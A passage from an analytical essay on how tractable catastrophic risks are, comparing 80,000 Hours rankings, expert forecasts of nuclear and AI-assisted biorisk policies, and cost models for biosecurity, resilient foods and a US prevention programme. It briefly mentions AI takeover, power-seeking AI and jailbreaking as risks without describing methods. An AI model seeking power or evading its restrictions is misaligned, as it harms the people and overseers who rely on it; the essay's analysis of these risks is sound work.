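The last column combines tractability with neglectedness, so it isn't a measure of s. An opportunity counts only if nobody has already funded it. For example, staff could name useful work on climate change, including research on clean technology, preparations for adapting to a warmer climate and campaigns for carbon pricing, but all of it was already well funded in general. They left climate change off their list of priorities for that reason, not because they thought the work would fail.

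The assessment of nuclear war was more mixed. Policy work outside the United States had little funding, but staff thought it would be very difficult, which is a judgement about tractability. Some experts told them that advocacy and public engagement inside the United States were underfunded.

Staff were uncertain about AI mostly because a major donor had recently entered the young field, and they didn't know how much room was left for other donors. They put AI in their second tier of priorities and planned to monitor it. A year later, 80,000 Hours had AI at the top of its list, although it used similar factors.

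Pandemics came first. Coefficient Giving's staff knew of many ways to prepare, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles of treatments and controls on dangerous research. These were expensive, but government spending left large gaps, and philanthropists could fill some of them directly or try to influence that spending. Coefficient Giving had a more specific idea of what an extra dollar would buy for pandemics than for the other three risks.

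Low spending didn't guarantee a good rating. Very little money went to preventing damage from large volcanic eruptions, but staff had heard few ideas beyond research and better prediction, and saw few suitable opportunities. In the 80,000 Hours system, volcanoes would score well on neglectedness and badly on solvability.

A problem's rating also depended on how broadly it was defined. Coefficient Giving assessed research into geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate) and its governance separately from other work on climate change. This area had very little funding and "possibly very strong opportunities", and it ranked in the second tier, two tiers above the rest of climate work.

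### How the 80,000 Hours list changed

The first ranking with scores, from 2016, covered ten areas. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, an online reference, 80,000 Hours concluded that work on AI was over a thousand times more promising than work on health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area, a gap of more than six points. These total scores predate the switch to percentages per doubling, so nobody can derive values of s from them.

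Climate change moved down in October 2024. In 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, the organisation took it out of the most pressing problems and placed it beside global health in a lower category. It gave these main reasons:

- Climate change is much less neglected than the other problems on the list. One estimate of yearly climate finance had risen from $640 billion in 2019/20 to $1.265 trillion, about ten times global funding for biosecurity and over 3,000 times the funding for work on factory farming.
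- People have already made substantial progress. In 2014, the policies then in force implied warming of about 3.9°C by 2100, compared with about 2.7°C under the policies of 2024.
- Warming is much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause human extinction.

None of these reasons is that extra effort would achieve little. The second suggests that at least part of the problem responds to effort, since falling technology costs and stronger policies had improved the outlook. That progress also made the remaining problem smaller. Past progress can therefore raise an estimate of tractability while lowering the score for scale.

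Climate finance almost exactly doubled between the two estimates, but s can't be measured directly from this change. The totals include commercial investment as well as deliberate effort, and 80,000 Hours attributes the better outlook to policy and technology over a longer period, without saying what the extra money achieved.

The same update moved factory farming up the list. 80,000 Hours called it "moderately tractable", the phrase Hilton had used for AI, and put yearly spending on it at about $410 million. It ranked the problem roughly level with smaller existential risks such as nuclear weapons, but below AI, which it thought could plausibly have a single-digit or even double-digit percentage chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Since AI and factory farming have the same tractability rating, the difference in their ranking must come from something other than tractability.

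80,000 Hours did consider low tractability for a new category of "emerging challenges", such as the moral status of digital minds. It acknowledged that progress on these might be very hard, and asked how anyone would increase society's understanding of digital minds. It still recommended them to suitable people, because some had only dozens of full-time workers and early entrants could shape a whole field. It noted that AI safety had been in a similar position about a decade earlier.

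In June 2025, 80,000 Hours stopped listing nuclear weapons as a separate problem and made them part of great power conflict, because nuclear risks are a major component of the most worrying scenarios for a war between great powers. It described the change as consolidating related problems and didn't claim that nuclear work had become less tractable. The profile of nuclear weapons is still online with its own ratings, but "somewhat tractable" now describes only one part of a listed problem. The wider problem also includes the diplomacy and politics that determine whether great powers go to war, and doubling the effort there could have a very different effect.

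AI, by contrast, went from one problem to several. The 2025 update added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize and perhaps keep extraordinary power. 80,000 Hours was unsure how likely or severe these would be, but thought that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover because so few people worked on them. It also said the problem might seem less pressing once more people had studied it. The 1% from 2017 covered a single AI problem with a narrower focus, so it doesn't automatically apply to either of the new ones.

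In the version of the list that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, power-seeking AI systems ranked first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. The emerging challenges ranked fourth, and great power conflict, which now included nuclear weapons, ranked fifth. Factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health followed, and climate change ranked ninth and last.

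80,000 Hours has treated AI and pandemics as top issues since 2016, and now considers AI even more urgent because artificial general intelligence might arrive as soon as 2030. That reason concerns timing rather than tractability.

80,000 Hours ranks climate change last, but it regards even the issues near the bottom of its ranking as far more pressing than most of the problems people choose for their careers.

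### Whether the ratings explain the rankings

A reader called OmariZi noticed that the short ratings in the profiles didn't seem to produce the order of the list. At the time they read:

| Problem | Priority | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Top | Very large | Somewhat neglected | Moderate |
| Nuclear security | Second-highest | Large | Not very neglected | Somewhat to moderate |
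| Factory farming | Lower | Large | Moderately neglected | Moderate |

80,000 Hours rated factory farming at least as highly as nuclear security in every column, yet gave it a lower priority. OmariZi suspected that 80,000 Hours was also making a judgement about long-term value that the ratings didn't show.

Ben, replying for 80,000 Hours, said that the ranking was partly a judgement call and that the numerical summaries explained it better than the short phrases did. 80,000 Hours rated AI and factory farming similarly for neglectedness and solvability, but rated the scale of AI 100 to 1,000 times higher, mainly because AI might contribute to existential risk or have other very long-term effects.

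It also shows how imprecise the adjectives are. In this comparison, the adjacent grades "large" and "very large" were four to six points apart. If "somewhat" and "moderately" tractable were as far apart, they would span the whole hundredfold range in which Kwa expects most problems to fall, but they might equally describe almost the same value of s. Nuclear security is rated only half a verbal grade below AI, and Ben described the solvability of AI and factory farming as similar, so these ratings don't show that tractability differs between the problems by more than the rubric's imprecision. Scale, by contrast, differs by a factor of 1,000 between Hilton's 10% for AI and the 0.01% for nuclear war.

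In another discussion, Arden Koehler, the website director of 80,000 Hours, told a reader how it produced its rankings. Staff and outside advisers answer surveys about their personal rankings, and staff then discuss the results without adding up votes or using a formula. One "point person" decides the final order. For the list of problems that was Koehler, who accepted that this gave one person's views an outsized influence. Earlier versions of the list also served as a starting point, which staff adjusted as new information came in. A change in the world or a new survey could move a problem before anyone had rewritten its profile.

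Koehler also explained why the scores had been removed. Staff didn't think that the rough calculations behind them "were actually driving our views", and the numbers seemed more precise than they were. This is hard to reconcile with Ben's reply, which had referred a puzzled reader to the numbers for the real explanation. It also gives less reason to rely on the 1% for AI. If such calculations didn't drive the staff's views, AI's high ranking isn't evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours had a well-founded estimate of s. Koehler did maintain that scale, tractability and neglectedness substantially shape the ranking, so the staff still used these factors even though they no longer trusted the calculations.

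The reader who had asked the question suggested building a new scoring model from the factors that actually drove the staff's views, and encouraged 80,000 Hours to try a formal method of combining opinions, as forecasting groups do, to see whether the results differed. Arden Koehler wasn't sure that a new model should be a priority for an organisation with two research staff, and expected it to give the same misleading impression of precision. The concern about precision is a fair objection to publishing a single total but a weaker one to publishing a range, since readers would learn more from "between 0.3% and 10% per doubling" than from "moderately tractable" and would also see how uncertain the staff were.

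Other readers worried about whose opinions went into the surveys, which 80,000 Hours doesn't publish. One noted that its website listed only six outside advisers, all closely linked to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. Koehler replied that the organisation consulted many more people than it listed, and that it more often struggled to find credible experts with time to help than people who shared its values. The choice of advisers could matter a great deal for tractability. Specialists in arms control or vaccine development know which projects have failed and why, but they may favour their own field. Generalists can compare several fields but know each one less well.

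One participant proposed separate rankings for separate goals. They guessed that farmed animals would rank first for improving welfare over the next few decades, pandemics for reducing the risk of a global catastrophe over the same period, and AI for reducing the risk of extinction this century. Each ranking would need its own tractability estimates, because the same doubling of effort could have a high s for one goal and a low s for another. For example, better vaccines might prevent a large share of the deaths from ordinary pandemics but do little against a pathogen designed to evade them.

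## Expert forecasts of how far specific measures would cut risk

A rating such as "1% per doubling" covers everything a field might do with more money. Forecasters can more easily judge a single named measure, because they can picture what it would change. They estimate the probability of a disaster as things stand and the probability if governments or companies adopt the measure, and the difference is the measure's estimated effect. The Forecasting Research Institute has put such questions to specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, in studies of nuclear war and of epidemics that people might cause with the help of AI.

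### Six policies against a nuclear catastrophe

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a later survey, completed by all but three participants, they asked how each of six policies would change that probability, and how all six together would change it.

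A treaty between the United States and Russia might make people more hopeful simply because signing it would be a sign of better relations. Williams and colleagues told participants to ignore such signs and count only the policy's own effects. Those effects are the right basis for estimating tractability, since a donor can pay for a treaty campaign but not for the better relations that made the treaty possible.

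| Policy | Reduction in risk, median expert | Reduction in risk, median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| "Failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch | 20% | 10% |
| Joint risk assessment of AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
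| All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six | 50% | 42% |

The two groups gave similar estimates of the percentage by which the whole package would cut risk, although their baselines differ by a factor of five. The absolute reductions are much further apart, at 2 percentage points for the median expert and 0.3 for the median superforecaster. Estimates of the percentage cut also varied widely within each group, from 31% to 80% among the middle half of experts and from 24% to 75% among the middle half of superforecasters.

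If the policies worked independently, the experts' six separate estimates would multiply to a 65% reduction. Their lower figure of 50% suggests that they expected some overlap, perhaps because a crisis network and a failsafe review could both stop the same false alarm from ending in a launch. The superforecasters' separate estimates multiply to only 36%, less than they gave the package. (Multiplying medians that come from different people is a rough check at best.)

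A few participants thought the policies would backfire. For example, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that changing the president's sole authority would raise the risk, because it could slow an American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect smaller benefits from policy in general.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

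The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert's answers were:

- 0.3% as a baseline
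- 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus
- 0.4% if AI had done so but strong safeguards were in place

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against *jailbreaking*, tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

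The size of this effect depends on the comparison. The safeguards remove 68% of the risk in the world where AI has the dangerous capability, and 89% of the risk that the capability added. They don't reduce risk below the baseline, because the risk with safeguards is 0.4% and the baseline is 0.3%. An analyst who uses the 68% figure in a formula whose scale term is based on the baseline risk will credit the safeguards with removing risk that the scale term doesn't include.

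The institute reports that superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities, and that both groups expected safeguards to help substantially. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar estimate using a model. It puts the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI both helped with planning and raised the share of science graduates able to make such viruses by 10 percentage points. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, though with high uncertainty. They could see the author's estimate, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent forecasts would be.

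### Forecasts about AI itself

The epidemic study is partly a forecast of what AI policy could achieve, because it considers restrictions on AI models. However, it covers only one danger and leaves out loss of control, which most alignment research aims to prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a broader three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Early results show that experts expect AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagree about how fast they will come. Such forecasts can help estimate deadlines for safety work, but they don't provide a value for s because they don't compare the risk with more and less of that work.

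Neither the nuclear study nor the epidemic study included a question about a doubling of money or staff. For AI, forecasters might be asked to estimate the probability of an AI takeover by 2040, and then to estimate it again if an anonymous donor doubled the number of alignment researchers from next year onwards. If the question didn't mention a donor, a forecaster might assume that the workforce would double only if the danger had become obvious, and so give a higher risk for the world with more researchers.

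### From a policy's effect to a per-doubling figure

"This package would halve the risk" sounds like a tractability of 50%, but nobody can buy the package directly. A donor buys a campaign, which may fail, and governments might have adopted the policy anyway. The conversion therefore needs three more numbers: the cost of the campaign (C), the chance of adoption that the campaign adds (a), and current spending on the problem (R). If b is the share of the risk that the policy removes once adopted, then under logarithmic returns

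s = (a × b) / log₂(1 + C/R)

Here is the calculation for the nuclear package, with assumed costs. Suppose each of the six policies needs a $500 million campaign, and the campaigns run for three years. They cost $3 billion in all, or $1 billion a year. That equals 80,000 Hours' estimate of total yearly spending on nuclear security, so the campaigns amount to exactly one doubling and s is simply a × b:

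| Added chance that governments adopt all six | s, using the experts' 50% | s, using the superforecasters' 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

Lowering the chance of adoption from 50% to 5% cuts tractability tenfold, while switching from one panel to the other barely changes it. The bottom row is much more realistic, because governments can't be more likely to adopt all six policies than the least likely one, and the median expert gave the fissile material treaty a 6.5% chance even with $500 million to support it.

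That calculation gives no credit for partial success. Williams and colleagues asked how likely each policy was within roughly the next three years, and how likely it would be if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. Their medians make it possible to estimate each campaign separately:

| Policy | Experts: chance of adoption without and with the money | Share of risk removed | Superforecasters: chance without and with the money | Share of risk removed |
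|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 15%, 25% | 2.5% | 10%, 18% | 1.2% |
| Failsafe reviews | 15%, 30% | 3.0% | 7%, 10% | 0.3% |
| AI risk assessment | 20%, 30% | 2.0% | 9%, 12% | 0.2% |
| Test ban | 6.5%, 10% | 0.4% | 5%, 7% | 0.1% |
| Sole authority | 10%, 20% | 1.0% | 4%, 5% | 0.03% |
| Fissile material treaty | 5%, 6.5% | 0.1% | 5%, 9% | 0.1% |
| Total for one doubling | | About 9% | | About 2% |

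The panels roughly agreed about the package but disagreed about tractability. Superforecasters expected less than the other panel did, both from each policy on its own and from the money, and these two differences multiply to a gap of more than fourfold.

These totals are sensitive to the method of calculation. They subtract one group median from another, which isn't the same as taking the median of each person's own difference. For the crisis network, the median expert's own forecast rose by a factor of 1.4 with funding, whereas the group medians of 15% and 25% imply 1.7. Using the personal ratios throughout lowers the totals to about 6% and 1%. There is also a smaller error in the opposite direction, because the baseline forecasts presumably already include some chance of adoption. Correcting this raises the experts' figure for the crisis network from 2.5% to 2.9%.

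The choice of R matters at least as much. If R is the $30 million a year that philanthropists spend, an extra $1 billion a year is about five doublings, and the totals of 9% and 2% become 1.8% and 0.4% per doubling. The $500 million covers only persuasion. Governments would have to pay for the communications network itself, and including their spending in C would lower s further.

Williams and colleagues chose the policies partly for their potential to affect the risk and their chance of adoption. A first doubling of resources might pay for measures as good as these, but the next would have to fund weaker ones or spend more on the same ones, so the result is little help in judging whether returns are logarithmic. Williams and colleagues also caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of a policy's value may lie in preventing wars far larger than the one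 they asked about. A policy that cuts the chance of 10 million deaths by 9% could cut the chance of human extinction by much more or much less.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Nobody will be able to score most of these answers. If there is no nuclear catastrophe by 2045, that will hardly show which group forecast better, because the median expert gave that outcome a 95% chance and the median superforecaster 99%. The estimated effects of policies are even harder to check, because governments will either adopt the crisis network or not, and no one will be able to observe what would have happened otherwise.

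One substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues for it, and Williams and colleagues tried it. The experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' median forecast of catastrophe gave a median probability of 25% themselves, compared with 2% among the best predictors. But skill at this task did not correlate significantly with views on how well policies work, so it can't help anyone choose between high and low estimates of b.

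Some steps in the chain can be tested sooner. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All could use the internet, and some could also use AI models from the summer of 2025.

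| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Anyone who overestimates how much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic will also overestimate how much risk safeguards could remove. Participants in the 2025 epidemic study had underestimated AI on a different measure. Most thought it wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

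The trial also shows that skilled forecasters and specialists can agree and still be wrong, as the superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists were about AI in the laboratory. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, treats disagreement between such groups as a guide to how uncertain their forecasts are. Disagreement is useful for this, but agreement may reflect a shared error. After learning the trial's results and seeing each other's predictions, the forecasters gave closer estimates of epidemic risk, but the median moved only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

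Small changes of wording can matter too. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on LEAP because of an error involving a question that asked for a *metaprediction*, a forecast of what other people will judge rather than of the event itself. Long surveys of conditional probabilities are hard even for careful people. In the nuclear study, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons. Williams and colleagues dropped those answers, which made up less than 5% of the total. The order of questions could also affect answers. Someone who has just estimated that six policies would each reduce risk slightly may feel obliged to give a large reduction for the package. Researchers could test this by asking half the panel about the package first.

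The samples are small, especially for narrower questions. For example, only ten experts estimated the effect of a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between the United States and China, and their median estimate was a 25% reduction in risk. Few participants in the nuclear study came from eastern Europe or East Asia, although the policies depend on governments there. Williams and colleagues concede that their list of policies leaned towards "dove"-ish ones and may have neglected options that strengthen deterrence.

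A panel's estimate of s could still be useful when its members disagree about the size of the risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that, in the institute's 2022 tournament, biosecurity experts put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens a hundred times higher than superforecasters did. Participants didn't write down their reasons for those answers, because the organisers feared that discussion would spread dangerous information. If two such groups agreed that a measure would remove a third of the risk, they could use the same b and would disagree only about scale. The nuclear package gives some evidence that such agreement is possible. But people without a detailed model of a risk may choose a round fraction such as "half" however large they think the risk is, and their answers would then agree but contain little information.

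## Cost models of pandemic, nuclear and food-supply risk reduction

A cost model estimates what a programme would cost and how much of a risk it would remove, usually to show how much good a dollar does. Cost models seldom give a result per doubling of resources, but a reader can derive one from these estimates and a figure for current spending on the problem.

### From a budget to a per-doubling figure

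Let D be the programme's spending on top of existing resources (R), and f the fraction of the risk that the programme removes. Spending rises from R to R + D, which is log₂((R + D)/R) doublings. With constant-proportion returns, the *implied tractability* is

s = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/log₂((R + D)/R))

Suppose a field receives $1 billion a year, and another $3 billion a year would remove 19% of the risk. Spending would quadruple, which is two doublings. If each doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk, two doublings leave 81% of the original risk, so s is 10%.

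Logarithmic returns would give 9.5% here, and the two methods agree closely whenever f is small. R and D must also cover the same period, so the formula can't combine a programme's total cost with a yearly budget.

The choice of R can greatly change the answer. For a $10 million programme that removes 1% of a risk, s is 1% if the field already has $10 million, 7% if it has $100 million, and 50% if it has $1 billion. When R is large, the programme is a small part of a doubling, and using the formula means assuming that the rest would go to work of similar quality. That is unlikely if the programme's designers chose the best opportunities available.

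As before, most of this error cancels if the analyst uses the same R for neglectedness.

### Health systems and engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons with the cost of reducing smaller biological threats. They took their programme from a 2012 World Bank report, which estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year for five years. From this, they estimated that a century of protection would cost about $250 billion, or an average of $2.5 billion a year, assuming that maintenance would be cheaper than the initial work but that the whole system would need occasional upgrades.

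The World Bank also suggested that these improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the same 20% reduction in deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed only a 1% reduction in extinction risk, because anyone who built a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably have designed it to defeat medical countermeasures.

They then calculated the cost of saving a year of life as C/(N × L × f), where C is the programme's cost, N the expected number of events in a century and L the years of life lost in each. For extinction they set L at about 10^16, roughly what 10 billion people would live through in 1.6 million years. They estimated N in three ways:

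| Basis for the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 |
| Risk assessments of research on dangerous viruses, with a guess that 1 in 10,000 resulting pandemics would be existential | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extrapolation from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 |

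The risk estimates differ by a factor of up to 12,500, but f is 1% in every row. All the historical evidence in the paper concerns how often attacks happen and how many people they kill. For example, Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used or may have used biological weapons. They knew of no quantitative assessment of how much the almost $13 billion the US government planned to spend on health security in 2017 had reduced the chance of an attack or a natural pandemic.

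They concluded that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. As they pointed out, this comparison doesn't depend on the $250 billion, because both sides share the same cost, but it does depend on the 1%. The cheapest result for a smaller threat was $250,000 per year of life, about 156 times the highest figure for extinction. On that least favourable estimate of the risk, the advantage disappears if better health systems would remove less than about 0.006% of the extinction risk. Someone who expects a carefully designed pathogen to defeat ordinary hospitals could reasonably believe the reduction would be that small.

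With D at $2.5 billion a year, the implied tractability is:

| Existing yearly spending (R) | Doublings | s if the programme removes 1% | s if it removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (lower 80,000 Hours figure for engineered pandemics) | 1.81 | 0.55% | 12% |
| $13 billion (US health security, 2017) | 0.25 | 3.9% | 58% |
| $130 billion (broadest world total) | 0.03 | 31% | More than 99.9% |

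The bottom row is implausible because it would mean that doubling all spending on disease outbreaks almost eliminates pandemics. The top row is more plausible for extinction risk, but it is close to Wiblin's 1% for AI only because Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 1%. It restates their assumption in another unit, so it isn't independent evidence about tractability. The 20% has slightly more support because it came from a study of health systems, but it is still a projection, and it concerns pandemics in general.

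Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought there were probably far cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. One of their examples was the three-person unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention for less than $1 million a year. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of around $77 million. If the biological unit's budget rose from $1 million to $100 million a year and this removed the same 1% of extinction risk as the health programme, the reduction would cost one twenty-fifth as much. However, s would be only 0.15%, because a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings. Spending in a tiny field can therefore be highly cost-effective even when s is low.

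### Food without sunlight, compared with AI safety

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block much of the sunlight for 5–10 years and destroy most harvests. *Resilient foods* are ones that people could still produce, such as mushrooms grown on wood, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) asked whether preparing to produce these foods would protect humanity's long-term future more cheaply than AI safety research.

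They used a *Monte Carlo model*, which handles uncertain inputs by repeated sampling. The computer draws a value for every input from a range that the researchers have chosen, calculates the cost-effectiveness of both kinds of work and repeats the process, in this case 32,000 times. The model has two versions. Denkenberger supplied the inputs for the first, partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk, and Sandberg supplied those for the second. The ranges below run from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

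| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of planning and research | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which the work stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | Mean of about 0.6% | Mean of about 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential that such a war would destroy | 1–90%, mean 42% | 5–10%, mean 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 3–90%, mean 30% | 10–50%, mean 20% |

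Some of these inputs are based on observations. The probability of war reflects the decades that have passed without one, and the survey version also uses an analysis of how false alarms could lead to a launch. Denkenberger and colleagues checked the cost against the budgets of agricultural research centres and the cost of pilot plants for new chemical processes, usually $1–20 million per plant.

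The last row, f, is opinion in both versions. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that works on resilient foods, sent the survey to 32 researchers. Eight replied. Four of them were affiliated with ALLFED, and two were among the paper's authors. One question asked what percentage of a nuclear war's long-term impact would be avoided by spending about $100 million on resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this wording presupposes some benefit, and that people at ALLFED might overestimate it.

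For AI, the model takes tractability directly as an input. Denkenberger and colleagues adapted earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, and assumed that doubling all work on AI safety would avert 0.1–10% of the bad scenarios. The mean is 3% and the median is 1%, the same as Wiblin's figure. With an eventual field of about 500 researchers, each new researcher would remove an average of 0.006% of the risk. Denkenberger and colleagues multiplied this average by 1.4 to get the value of the first researcher added, and by 2.3 to account for the further researchers each recruit attracts. They concluded that a career costing $6 million would remove about 0.02% of the AI risk.

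The model produced these comparisons:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey version: cost-effectiveness relative to AI safety | Survey version: confidence that foods do better | Sandberg's version: cost-effectiveness relative to AI safety | Sandberg's version: confidence that foods do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average over the programme | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
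| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 4 times | 93% |

The confidence figures measure how often the foods do better given the chosen ranges. They don't account for the possibility that the ranges or the model's structure are wrong, which Denkenberger and colleagues consider the larger source of uncertainty. The two versions also hide a disagreement about milder disasters. The survey's respondents estimated on average that a sudden 10% fall in world food production would destroy 13% of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg's mean estimate was 0.03%.

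Converting the food programme gives values of s that depend heavily on what counts as existing work:

| Existing spending (R) | Survey version: $100 million removes 30% | Sandberg's version: $40 million removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (direct work on resilient foods so far) | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| $30 million (including some commercial development) | 16% | 17% |
| $1 billion (a year of all nuclear security work) | 93% | 98% |

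The first row matches the programme's boundaries best. Even there, s rises from 0.5% to 29% across the survey version's range for f, which runs from 3% to 90%. The bottom row compares the cost of a food programme with spending that mostly goes to preventing war, so it is weak evidence about either.

At 4–5% per doubling, resilient foods look only slightly more tractable than AI safety in the same model. The two differ more in neglectedness. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated direct spending on resilient foods at under $1 million, and compared the next dollar spent there with a dollar given to AI safety after that field had received $3 billion.

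This makes the 400-fold advantage sensitive to the estimate that existing spending is only $1 million. With logarithmic returns starting from that amount, the next dollar is about 18 times as good as the average dollar of an $80 million programme, which explains most of the gap between 20 and 400. (One sentence in the paper puts this multiplier at about 5, which is inconsistent with the paper's own results.) Companies have also developed some of these foods for ordinary markets, and Denkenberger and colleagues say that useful commercial spending could easily run to tens of millions of dollars. If existing spending is $30 million, the multiplier falls to about 2 and the advantage to about 40. They respond that the first steps are cheap and nobody has taken them. For example, national leaders could do a lot with these foods in a disaster if they just knew the foods existed.

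Denkenberger and colleagues tested the result by moving inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They had to change three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, including f in both, before AI safety became the better use of the next dollar. But they varied only the inputs for food and kept the 3% for AI fixed. If only the AI figure changed, a mean of 18% per doubling would cancel the sixfold advantage of the 100 millionth dollar in the survey version, and 12% would cancel the fourfold advantage in Sandberg's. Both are high for a field with $3 billion, but they are within the range that Kwa considers normal. No possible value of s would cancel a 400-fold advantage.

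A companion model covers disasters that disable electricity and industry, such as a severe solar storm. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues found that the comparison with AI safety was much closer, with 50–88% confidence in favour of spending about $40 million on preparations. They still thought AI safety was the more important problem and deserved more money in total.

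### A $400 billion programme for the United States

Most of the extinction models depend on the value of people who may live in the distant future. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that governments should spend more even if only people alive today matter. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

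The budget combines public proposals with rough allowances. Ten years of spending at the rate President Biden requested for pandemic preparedness would cost $176 billion. A network to monitor American wastewater and waterways for new pathogens would cost $122 billion, and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention would cost under $1 billion. The budget also allows up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear and AI risk. The total is about $320 billion, rounded up to $400 billion.

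They assumed that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, and considered 0.5 points a more reasonable estimate. To make the lower figure plausible, they asked readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claimed that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This restates the assumption without adding evidence for it. The 2025 version, a book chapter, keeps the same budget and both figures.

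The rest is standard cost-benefit analysis. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounting at 7% a year for ten years gives a benefit of $646 billion.

Finding f requires a baseline. Shulman and Thornley combined Ord's estimates for the three risks into at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Removing 0.1 points is then 5.4% of the risk, and removing 0.5 points is 27%. The programme costs $40 billion a year, which gives:

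| Existing yearly spending (R) | s if the risk falls by 0.1 points | s if it falls by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| $13 billion | 2.7% | 14% |
| $130 billion | 13% | 56% |

The $4 billion combines their figures for American biosecurity ($3 billion in 2019) and AI safety (under $100 million a year) with 80,000 Hours' estimate of $1 billion for nuclear security. R matters less here than it did for the health programme, at least between the first two rows, because the new spending is several times the existing spending. Each value of s is still calculated from the assumed cut in risk, so none of them is evidence for that assumption.

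The programme would pass the cost-benefit test with a smaller risk reduction than Shulman and Thornley assumed. At $400 billion, it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or 3.3% of the baseline. With R at $4 billion, that is about 1% per doubling. If the baseline is right and tractability is 1%, the programme's benefits to Americans would therefore just cover its cost, even with the low value of life and the high discount rate.

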